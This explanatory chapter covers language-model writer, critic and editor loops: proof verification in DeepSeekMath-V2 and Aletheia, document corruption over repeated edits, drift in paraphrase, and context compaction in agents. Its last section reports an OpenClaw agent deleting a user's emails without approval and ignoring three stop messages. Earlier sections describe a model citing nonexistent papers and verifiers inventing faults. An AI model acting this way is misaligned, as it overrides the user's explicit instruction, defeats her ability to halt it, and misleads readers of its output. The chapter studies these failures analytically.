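Self-Refine gained almost nothing in mathematics because its critic, ChatGPT, approved nearly every answer. But since 2025, the writer, critic and editor arrangement has had its strongest results in mathematical proofs. These newer systems produce full proofs instead of final numbers, so the critic has steps to inspect, and their developers put much of their effort into the critic.

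Every step in a proof must follow from earlier steps, the problem's assumptions or known theorems. One false step can invalidate the argument even if its conclusion is true. Developers usually train models in mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, which does not teach the models to notice false steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed that models trained this way often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Their team at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore first trained a verifier to check proofs, then used it to train the model that writes them.

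### Checking the verifier

The team collected 17,503 proof problems from a competition mathematics website and had an existing model write proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. The team then used reinforcement learning to train another model to list a proof's faults and grade it. The reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the expert's grade and $s'$ is the model's.

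Under this reward, a verifier that correctly grades a proof 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it reports does not exist. In a revision loop, an invented fault would lead the editor to try to repair a correct step. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's reports on whether the faults were real and justified the verifier's grade. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade reports in the same way, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

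The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so human ratings would have been stronger evidence.

### Rewarding the writer for admitting faults

When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same output, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made the self-assessment part of the writer's reward:

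$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the grade that the writer gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the writer's self-assessment. If $m=1$, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade | Writer's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

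A writer that cannot find a correct proof receives some reward only if it reports the failure. A refinement loop can later use the writer's grade of its own proof to decide whether to continue.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new examples to learn from. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. If enough confirmed reports supported the lowest grade the verifier had given, the proof received that grade. If none of the reported faults was real, the proof received the top grade, 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human grading. This was possible because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

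### Sixty-four proofs and sixty-four checks

In the final system, one model wrote, checked and revised the proofs. For the hardest problems, the search began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round, the program selected the 64 proofs with the best average grades and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported faults. The model wrote a revised proof for each pair, so one round could add 512 proofs. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds.

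Repeated checks help if the verifier catches a flaw only some of the time. Suppose it misses a certain flaw half the time, independently on each check. The flawed proof then passes five checks about 3% of the time and 64 checks practically never. But a flaw that the verifier cannot recognise will pass any number of checks.

A correct proof also has to pass all 64 checks. If the verifier invents a fault in 10% of its checks, a correct proof passes them all about once in 850 attempts. If it does so in 1% of them, the proof passes slightly more than half the time. Requiring all 64 checks to pass is therefore practical only if the verifier rarely invents faults, and the purpose of the meta-verifier was to make such errors rare.

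| Contest | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on a fifth | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results reach the gold-medal level, and the Putnam score was 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. Experts working with the team graded the proofs, so these are not official contest marks. The two 2024 contests were about a year old by then, so their solutions may have been in the training data.

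Shao and colleagues tested a simpler loop on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 IMO, with up to seven revisions of each proof. Average quality rose substantially as they allowed more revisions. But their own verifier graded the proofs, and the writer had been trained to score well with it, so some of the rise may be inflation like that seen with essays. The contest results are better evidence because people graded them.

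### A pipeline made only of prompts

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used existing models without further training. They ran the same pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and each model filled every role in its own runs.

1. The writer produces a solution. Its prompt demands rigour and allows a partial result if the model cannot find a complete one.
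2. The model reviews its draft and continues working on it. Gemini could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning in one call and nearly always used them up on the first draft, so this step gives it more room.
3. The critic goes through the solution step by step and lists its faults. A critical error breaks the argument, while a justification gap leaves a possibly true step without enough support.
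4. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and removes mistaken complaints, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier would.
5. The editor revises the solution, which then returns to the critic.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes five checks out of five, and rejects one if critical errors or major gaps persist.

Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure "some number of times" for each problem. They report that each of the three models correctly solved the same five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. Five of six is 83.3%, although the paper gives 85.7%. They print the proofs in full but report no official grading. Gemini's first solutions to two of the problems relied on hints, such as a suggestion to use mathematical induction. Later runs succeeded without hints but used more resources.

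The paper compares these results with tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on recent competitions. For each problem, each model wrote 32 solutions and chose one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena later ran the published pipeline with Gemini on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang released their code. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone. This is the best evidence for the pipeline, because an outside group ran the test on new problems. The test does not show how much of the gain came from extra computation.

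None of the three models solved the sixth IMO problem, which involves covering a grid with tiles. Gemini found an arrangement of 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that fewer tiles would not be enough. Its proof wrongly assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile that covers several rows can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's.

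Huang and Yang did not measure how often the critic was wrong. They thought it seldom missed critical errors but sometimes reported gaps that mathematicians would consider trivial.

### From contests to open problems

Contest problems have known solutions of a few pages that use standard theorems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that works on research questions as well as contest problems. A generator writes a solution, a verifier examines it and a reviser changes it. These steps repeat until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit on attempts.

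The team had noticed that a model could find flaws in its finished solution that it had missed while writing it, if it reviewed the solution without seeing the reasoning behind it. This may be because a long train of thought makes a wrong conclusion look well supported. Similarly, in the essay experiment, the judge that saw only the current draft agreed more closely with readers.

On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia returned solutions to 29 and scored 96% on those. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of its answers were right. Human experts graded its answers to both sets.

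In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Mathematicians then examined the solutions the verifier had accepted.

| Stage or finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed the verifier | 212 |
| Solutions that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
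| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |

More than two-thirds of the solutions that people could mark were flawed, even though the verifier had approved them. The same verifier could look far better on easier problems. With acceptance rates of $a=0.9$ for right solutions and $f=0.2$ for wrong ones, the share of accepted solutions that are right falls from 87% to 33% as the writer's accuracy falls from 60% to 10%. Aletheia's actual rates may differ, and errors in research mathematics are probably also harder to spot. (The model behind this run was weaker than the one that Aletheia used a few months later.)

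Of Aletheia's 63 correct solutions, 50 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia tends to choose the easiest interpretation of an ambiguous problem, even when an expert would see that it was unintended. A verifier using the same interpretation would have no grounds to reject the solution. Nine of the other 13 solutions were already in the literature, which matters for later claims of original discovery.

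Citations were another common source of error. Without web access, the model supported proofs with papers that did not exist. After training with a search tool, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes misreported their contents. One proof relied on a "classical result" that it attributed to a 1976 paper by Galambos, but the paper does not contain that result.

A smaller test used ten research questions from *First Proof* (2026), which Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. Aletheia ran twice, each time with a different base model. Both runs returned solutions to the same six questions and none to the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted considered at least one solution correct, although two of the seven who assessed question 8 disagreed. Nine of the twelve solutions were correct. Of the other three, one had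 a critical flaw, one was inadequate and one was based on a misreading of the question. The figure of six out of ten therefore depends on people choosing the better solution. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) notes that the system's developers ran the study, with help from other experts at Google.

### The loop against one long run

Feng and colleagues also tested the same base model without the loop. They gave the 13 Erdős problems Aletheia had solved to Deep Think, a Google system that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Deep Think solved eight of them with about twice as much computation. This comparison was biased towards Aletheia, since Deep Think could at best tie. Aletheia also outperformed Deep Think on the olympiad problems and doctoral-level exercises, which avoid this bias, at every level of computation tested.

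Other comparisons that give both methods the same resources favour the loop less. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), giving a model more reasoning at the start used computation more efficiently than checking its answer afterwards. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), models wrote programs along with formal proofs that the programs work, so software could check each attempt reliably. With the same total number of attempts, GPT-OSS-120B did better by starting afresh each time than by working in chains of up to 15 repairs. A Gemini model kept improving with more repair rounds, but the equal-attempts comparison covered only GPT-OSS-120B.

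A revision also takes nearly as many tokens as a new proof. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) gives the median lengths for a model with 30 billion parameters on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A first draft took 106,000 tokens, a check 28,700 and a revision 83,000. One check and one revision therefore use slightly more tokens than a second draft. Revising is worthwhile only if it is more likely to succeed than drafting again, as it was with the Blocksworld plans.

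These results support using computation for checking when the answer is a proof, but they don't establish that a revision loop generally beats one long run. Huang and Yang's explanation of their second step suggests that some of the gain came from getting around a limit on reasoning, so a model with a higher limit may gain less from the same loop.

### Reading a proof and checking it formally

All three pipelines use a model to read proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. With a proof assistant such as Lean, someone instead writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. The check fails if a step is missing or does not follow. Unlike an essay judge, the kernel is not affected by confident wording. Its false-accept rate is practically zero for the theorem as written.

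The formal theorem may still not be the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalising it forgot to require that the second number be prime, the proof would be trivial, because any such number $n$ equals $2+(n-2)$ and 2 is prime. Lean would accept this proof, but the conjecture would remain open. Lean would also have accepted Aletheia's 50 correct solutions to the wrong questions if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings. A person who understands the problem still has to read the formal statement, although this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

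Formal proofs are also long and laborious to write, and according to Feng and colleagues, formal systems cannot yet express the questions of interest in most areas of current research. Several recent projects therefore start with an informal proof and formalise it afterwards. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), a writer and a verifier revise a proof in prose until the verifier approves it. A second system then translates it into Lean and fills the gaps that appear. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof about a problem in mathematical physics, and Anthropic's Claude Code used it as the blueprint for about 10,000 lines of Lean.

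*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a compromise that uses no formal checker. A model rewrites the proof as a series of structured blocks, and separate calls check each block. Splitting up the work was not enough without the rewriting. When separate calls checked the original steps one at a time, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. It took about 56 calls per proof to find as many errors as a single call found by the ordinary method.

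### What proofs have that other texts lack

A contest problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it, so a closed loop can find and repair a mistake as long as the model knows the standard theorems. Aletheia's citation errors show how easily this advantage is lost in research proofs, which rely on other papers. The librarian's report lacks the advantage from the start because it depends on outside facts.

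Mathematicians also agree almost completely on which steps are valid. DeepSeek's experts could therefore check whether a reported fault was real and give grades that a model could learn from. There is no comparable way to confirm that an argument for Sunday opening is "unconvincing". Professional writers often disagreed even with a critic trained on expert edits.

A fault in a proof is also at a particular step, so the editor can often repair that step and leave the rest alone. In a report, though, adding the missing bus service might require changing the recommendation, the budget and the opening paragraph.

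Returning no answer is also more acceptable in mathematics than in report writing. Aletheia gave no solution to four of the ten research questions, and Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if they were more reliable, since checking takes so much of their time. A pipeline that rejects every draft is less useful to a librarian who needs a report for Monday's meeting.

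## Documents rewritten again and again

The editors described so far had to improve a text or repair a fault in it, but pipelines also give editors jobs that should leave the content unchanged, such as reorganising a file, translating a page or polishing the style. When several such jobs are done in a row, each starts from the previous one's output, so an early mistake can stay in the document unnoticed if nobody compares the result with the original.

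### An edit and its inverse

Judging an edit normally requires an expert to prepare the correct result for comparison. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. A model that carries out both correctly ends with the document it started from, so a program only has to compare the final document with the original.

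One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model's first instruction is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and its second is to merge the files back into one, in date order. If a payment disappears during the split, or its amount changes during the merge, the final ledger will differ from the original. Other edits convert the amounts to euros or put the entries into a different bookkeeping format.

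Each instruction goes to the model in a new session. Laban explains in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that the models can't distinguish an edit from its inverse, so they can't plan for the edit to be undone. Ten consecutive round trips make a relay of 20 edits, each starting from the previous output.

The full test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 such sets of documents and edits from 52 fields, including crystallography, music notation and subtitles. The documents are real, come from the web and are mostly a few pages long. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edits don't require. For the ledger, these include a chart of accounts and the organisation's expense policy.

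For each field, Laban and colleagues built a parser, a program that breaks a document into its meaningful parts, and a rule for scoring how well two versions match. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not. A language model would have been a poor substitute for the parsers. When the two versions were of similar length, GPT 5.4's ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

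### What ten round trips cost

The scores below are percentages, and a perfect model would stay at 100.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Scores fell by about 25% on average for the three best models and by 50% across all 19. Laban and colleagues describe this as a loss of content, but the scores are weighted, so a 25% loss does not mean that a quarter of the words are missing or wrong. A short test can also be misleading, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten.

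Python code was the main exception. After ten round trips, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98% on it, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. The models generally did better on code and on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging the ledger, did more damage than local changes to the wording.

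Four GPT models finished 6 points lower on average when Laban and colleagues gave them a basic harness for reading files, writing files and running code, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models could have used the tools to change a few lines and leave the rest of a file untouched, but they often rewrote files by hand instead. They also had two to five times as much text to read with the tools. The more capable models used code more often, from 10% of the time for GPT 4.1 to 45% for GPT 5.4. A better harness might therefore give a different result, although the researchers had deliberately left out tasks that a short program could do alone.

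### How the damage adds up

If a model lost the same share of its remaining score on every round trip, its score would follow the $p^n$ formula for a chain. GPT 5.4 keeps 94.3% of its score after one round trip, so the formula predicts $0.943^{10}$, or about 56%, after ten, but the measured figure is 71.5%. All 19 models score higher at the end than the formula predicts from their first round trip. GPT 5.4 loses 5.7% of its score on the first round trip, but only 0.8% of its remaining score on the tenth.

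Differences between documents could explain much of this. If GPT 5.4 handled two-thirds of the documents perfectly and the others kept 82.9% of their remaining score on each round trip, the average would be 94.3% after one round trip, 79.7% after five and 71.8% after ten. These figures are close to the measured scores. The fragile documents would lose most of their score in the early round trips, so later losses would be smaller.

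This example is too simple, because the average would never fall below 67%. In a longer relay, GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7% after 50 round trips and still falling. Repetition may also have slowed the losses. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the same pairs were repeated, and an edit can't delete the same payment twice. But Laban and colleagues still found new errors when edits were repeated.

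The damage accumulates at a falling rate, though they describe the errors as compounding. In the longer relays, round trips 5 to 25 did two to three times as much damage as round trips 25 to 50.

Individual documents also degrade less smoothly than the averages suggest. Many round trips leave a document almost intact, but a few lower its score by 10 to 30 points or more. Drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip account for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and an even larger share of every other model's. About 14% of GPT 5.4's runs had such a drop on the first round trip, and 55% had at least one by the tenth. If every round trip carried an independent 14% risk, 78% of runs would have had one by then, so the lower figure is further evidence that some documents are much safer than others. Stronger models have these drops later and less often.

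The kind of damage also depends on the model. Weaker models mostly delete content, while the leading ones mostly keep it but introduce errors. An altered amount in a ledger is harder to notice than a missing page because the ledger still looks complete.

Longer documents made the losses worse. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered its score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. Laban and colleagues conclude that document size and the number of edits multiply each other's effect. But the loss per 1,000 tokens grew only about fivefold over ten round trips, and it would have grown tenfold if each trip had added the same loss.

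The harm from the irrelevant files grew faster than the number of round trips. Removing the files raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 after ten. A test with a single edit would have missed nearly all of this benefit.

### What the simulation leaves out

A round trip gives one score for two edits, so it can't show which of them went wrong. A poor first edit can also score well if it is easy to reverse. Laban and colleagues had a model classify 12,409 individual steps, and it labelled about one in six as carrying out only part of the instruction. The scores may therefore overstate how well the models edit.

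Every edit must also have an inverse, which excludes requests such as "improve the style" that have many good results and no single inverse. Nobody in the simulation reviews the documents, while real users might notice a problem and ask for a correction or restore an earlier file. On the other hand, many real documents are longer than these, which would increase the damage.

After the paper attracted attention, its researchers clarified what it does and does not claim. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the work as a controlled evaluation and as part of an effort to understand the gap between strong benchmark results and performance on certain real tasks.

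The scores also describe models from March 2026 or earlier. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, and the versions tested were released 16 months apart. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 may well lose less. They nearly always reached the word count when given exact feedback, but that is only indirect evidence of how well they would preserve a ledger.

### Drift towards a kind of text

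Most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 comes from a few bad edits. Rewriting can also produce small changes that tend to go in the same direction each time. Perez, Kovač and colleagues studied such changes in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) using transmission chains, a method from research on human culture in which each person passes on what they received from the person before.

The researchers started with 20 texts written by people and ran five chains of 50 model calls from each. The model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. They tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, and measured the toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length of each version.

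They then looked for attractors, which are kinds of text towards which rewriting drifts from many different starting points. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 calls, $y_{50}$, from the value in the original text, $y_0$:

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0$$

If the same line applies to the next 50 calls, and $s$ is between 0 and 1, the values approach the attractor's position, $I/(1-s)$. The attractor's strength is $1-s$. Suppose that $y$ is length in characters, $I$ is 300 and $s$ is 0.25. The attractor is then at 400 characters, with a strength of 0.75. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 550 after one chain and about 438 after a second, while one of 200 would grow to 350 and then about 388.

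Perez and colleagues found an attractor by this definition for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it soon almost disappeared from most texts. Attractors were strongest when the model continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one, so texts seem to drift more when the model has more freedom to change them. The positions of the attractors depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them.

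A slope near zero means that the final value no longer depends much on the original, but the chains may still end at different values. With the two Llama 3 models, positivity split into two clusters, which a single attractor position can't describe. But the researchers also estimated the attractors from only the first ten calls, and these estimates agreed reasonably well with the texts after 50 calls.

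The result of a single call often predicted later results poorly. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was at first less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine calls Llama's was much less toxic.

### Translated a hundred times

A change in the facts usually matters to a reader, while drift in tone or length may not. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate texts from English into another language and back, 100 times in a row. The texts were 150 news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film scripts, each 100 to 200 words long. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked what share of the new version's claims were supported by the original.

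One article was originally about a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off, writing off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated it into Thai and back, which preserved the number but changed almost everything it referred to. In the version from the tenth round, a bus was fined $50,000. In the version from the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

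The losses were much smaller through French, German or Dutch than through Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai. On news articles, Llama lost facts about four times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less text in some of these languages during training.

Adding a second model didn't reliably help. When Llama and Mistral 7B were used together, the chain through Thai did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone, and the chain through French did worse than either. In the most complex chain, each round passed through four other languages. The original supported only 5.4% of the claims by the tenth round, and this fell only to 4% by the hundredth because so few supported claims were left.

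The researchers also had models rephrase 30 news articles in English. The wording quickly diverged from the original, while factual accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. All of these models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly today's leading systems would lose facts.

### Hedges that disappear

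A rewrite can keep every fact and still make a claim sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) call any change in expressed certainty, up or down, certainty distortion. In one of their examples, a radiology report gives a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase drops the hedge and attributes the finding to the disease. Similarly, a rewrite of the Sunday report could change "some residents might visit on Sundays" to "residents will visit on Sundays".

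Five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then compared the certainty of each pair of texts, in both orders. People often disagree about such comparisons, but GPT-5.4 mini's judgments correlated more closely with the human annotators' consensus (0.47) than the average annotator's did (0.34).

A single paraphrase changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences, depending on the model. Most of the models raised certainty at least one and a half times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often than it raised it in the radiology sentences. Larger models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of scientific findings when it rewrote them as news, slightly more than its smallest version did.

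Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output for five rounds and compared every version with the original. With the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round, and the rates then levelled off. With the radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain kept growing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five, while the share that sounded less certain hardly changed. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging expressions per hundred words, so later rounds had more to remove, though there may be other reasons.

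### When polishing stops changing the text

Levelling off can look like success if someone measures only how much the text changes. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers for ten rounds, asking it to improve clarity and style while preserving all claims and numbers. They measured the change in each round by edit distance (the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the next), divided by the length of the longer version.

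They also compared two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of 0, the model should always choose the most likely word.

| Measure | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts returned unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% |
| Average round at which this first happened | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| Average change in the last round | 0.55% | 0.03% |
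| Abstracts unchanged in the last round | 56% | 92% |

A text that the editor returns unchanged is a fixed point. If the same input always gave the same output, an abstract that reached a fixed point would never change again. At temperature 0, 8% of the abstracts changed in the last round even though all of them had already reached a fixed point, so this setting evidently did not remove all randomness from the model's output.

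Wu and colleagues describe the average change in round $t$, counting from zero, with a curve. At the default temperature it is

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t}+0.0070$$

The first term shrinks by about 60% each round, so most of the polishing is over after two or three rounds. The second term represents small changes that go on indefinitely, such as a different hyphen or phrase, and affect around 0.7% of the text. Fifteen abstracts from 2020, before language models were commonly used for writing, settled in much the same way.

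The evidence that the settled versions are better is weak. No human reader judged the abstracts. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of each of ten abstracts, preferred the last version every time, and gave it full marks for clarity, conciseness and scientific style. The style score rose from 4.1 after the first round to 5.0 after the tenth, although most of the editing was already done by then.

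A text that has stopped changing may still contain a mistake. Wu and colleagues propose that a pipeline stop once the edit distance stays below a small threshold, and they count a text as nearly settled when it changes by less than 2%. In an abstract of 1,500 characters, changing "may cause" to "causes" takes five single-character edits, or about 0.3%, so the rule would treat the change as trivial.

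Rewriting does not always settle on one version. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites research in which repeated paraphrasing often ended up alternating between two versions, much as some runs under exact feedback returned to earlier drafts. A program that compares each version only with the previous one would detect a change every time and never stop, so it should also check against older versions.

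### Remedies for sudden damage and slow drift

A severe error is easiest to catch immediately after the edit that caused it. For the ledger, a program could compare the number of payments and their total before and after each edit, and reject the edit if either changed. Where no such check exists, the pipeline could run the edit twice and compare the results. An accidental error is less likely to remove the same payment in both runs than in one, although both may fail on a difficult document.

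Those checks would miss a steady bias, because each version may differ only slightly from the last and a second run would probably have the same bias. The pipeline therefore has to compare each version with the original. Belem and colleagues suggest a verifier that rejects rewrites whose certainty differs from the source. Another option is to make each new version directly from the original, so that drift can't accumulate. That would help with the radiology sentences, but less with the scientific ones, where most of the drift occurred in the first rewrite.

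Mohamed and colleagues recommend a low temperature. In their test on 30 news articles translated through French, at a temperature near zero, Llama lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept losing them. Perez and colleagues also found that higher temperatures strengthened the attractors when a model rephrased a text. But the advice fails for hedges. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely word, as a model does at a temperature of zero, increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty.

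The two results are compatible if a low temperature removes random errors but makes a bias more consistent. Suppose a model drops a certain hedge 60% of the time when it chooses its words partly by chance. If it always chooses the more likely wording, it will drop the hedge every time. A low temperature is therefore reasonable for the ledger but risky for a medical report, unless something else protects the hedges.

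The evidence for restrictive prompts is more consistent, though they only reduce the problem. Mohamed and colleagues found that translations kept more of the facts when the prompt explicitly forbade adding, omitting or changing details. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty. Together, these instructions reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news versions. The remaining errors raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so the average looked nearly unbiased even though about 40% of the rewrites were still wrong.

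A stricter prompt would probably help less with severe errors. The instructions in DELEGATE-52 already specified each edit precisely, and the models at least partly carried them out in 94% of the steps checked.

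## Summaries that replace an agent's record

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, access to her email. In an agent, a program called a harness repeatedly runs a language model, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results to it. Yue asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, she explains in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a summary replaces the agent's earlier history. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. The agent started deleting emails, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

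The explanation comes only from her, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. A screenshot of the conversation shows the agent's commands but not the summary. Reports also differ on the damage. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database records only an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshot was meant to spare recent emails and any on a keep list, so "entire" may be too strong.

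The ignored stop messages are a separate failure. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. Yue told the agent three times to stop, and it carried on. Compaction could have removed an instruction from the start of the session, but these messages were new. The screenshot doesn't show whether the harness didn't pass them on while commands were running or the model received them and continued anyway.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause the first failure. They gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b a large inbox and nearly the same instruction. After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to go on but did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions,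 and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary lost it (37%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five continuation messages, so they may not be 100 independent trials. Yue's explanation is plausible on this evidence, though no experiment can confirm what happened in her inbox.

### How compaction works

Suppose the librarian asks an agent to answer 140 survey replies by email, but to send nothing until she has read the drafts.

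1. The harness keeps a history of every message, command and result, and sends all of it with each call to the model.
2. When the history nears a set length, the harness interrupts the task.
3. The harness asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far. The prompt typically asks what the agent has done, what comes next and which of the user's requests still apply.
4. The harness opens a new context with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and sometimes the last few steps. The model no longer receives the rest of the history.
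5. The agent continues. At the next compaction, the history begins with the previous summary.

If the summary reads "60 of 140 replies drafted; next, draft the rest and send them", it omits the librarian's condition, and nothing else in the new context suggests that there was one.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a forerunner of this technique in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step quickly without having read the book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books.

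An agent usually has to act on its summary without the original, while someone reading a book summary can still open the book. Compacting an agent's record over and over can also lose more detail than summarizing a book in stages. If a book has 16 sections and each later summary combines four earlier ones, every detail passes through three summaries. An agent's first instruction passes through every compaction. If each summary independently keeps a given detail 95% of the time, the detail survives the book's three summaries 86% of the time and an agent's sixteen compactions 44% of the time.

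### What happens to a rule after one compaction

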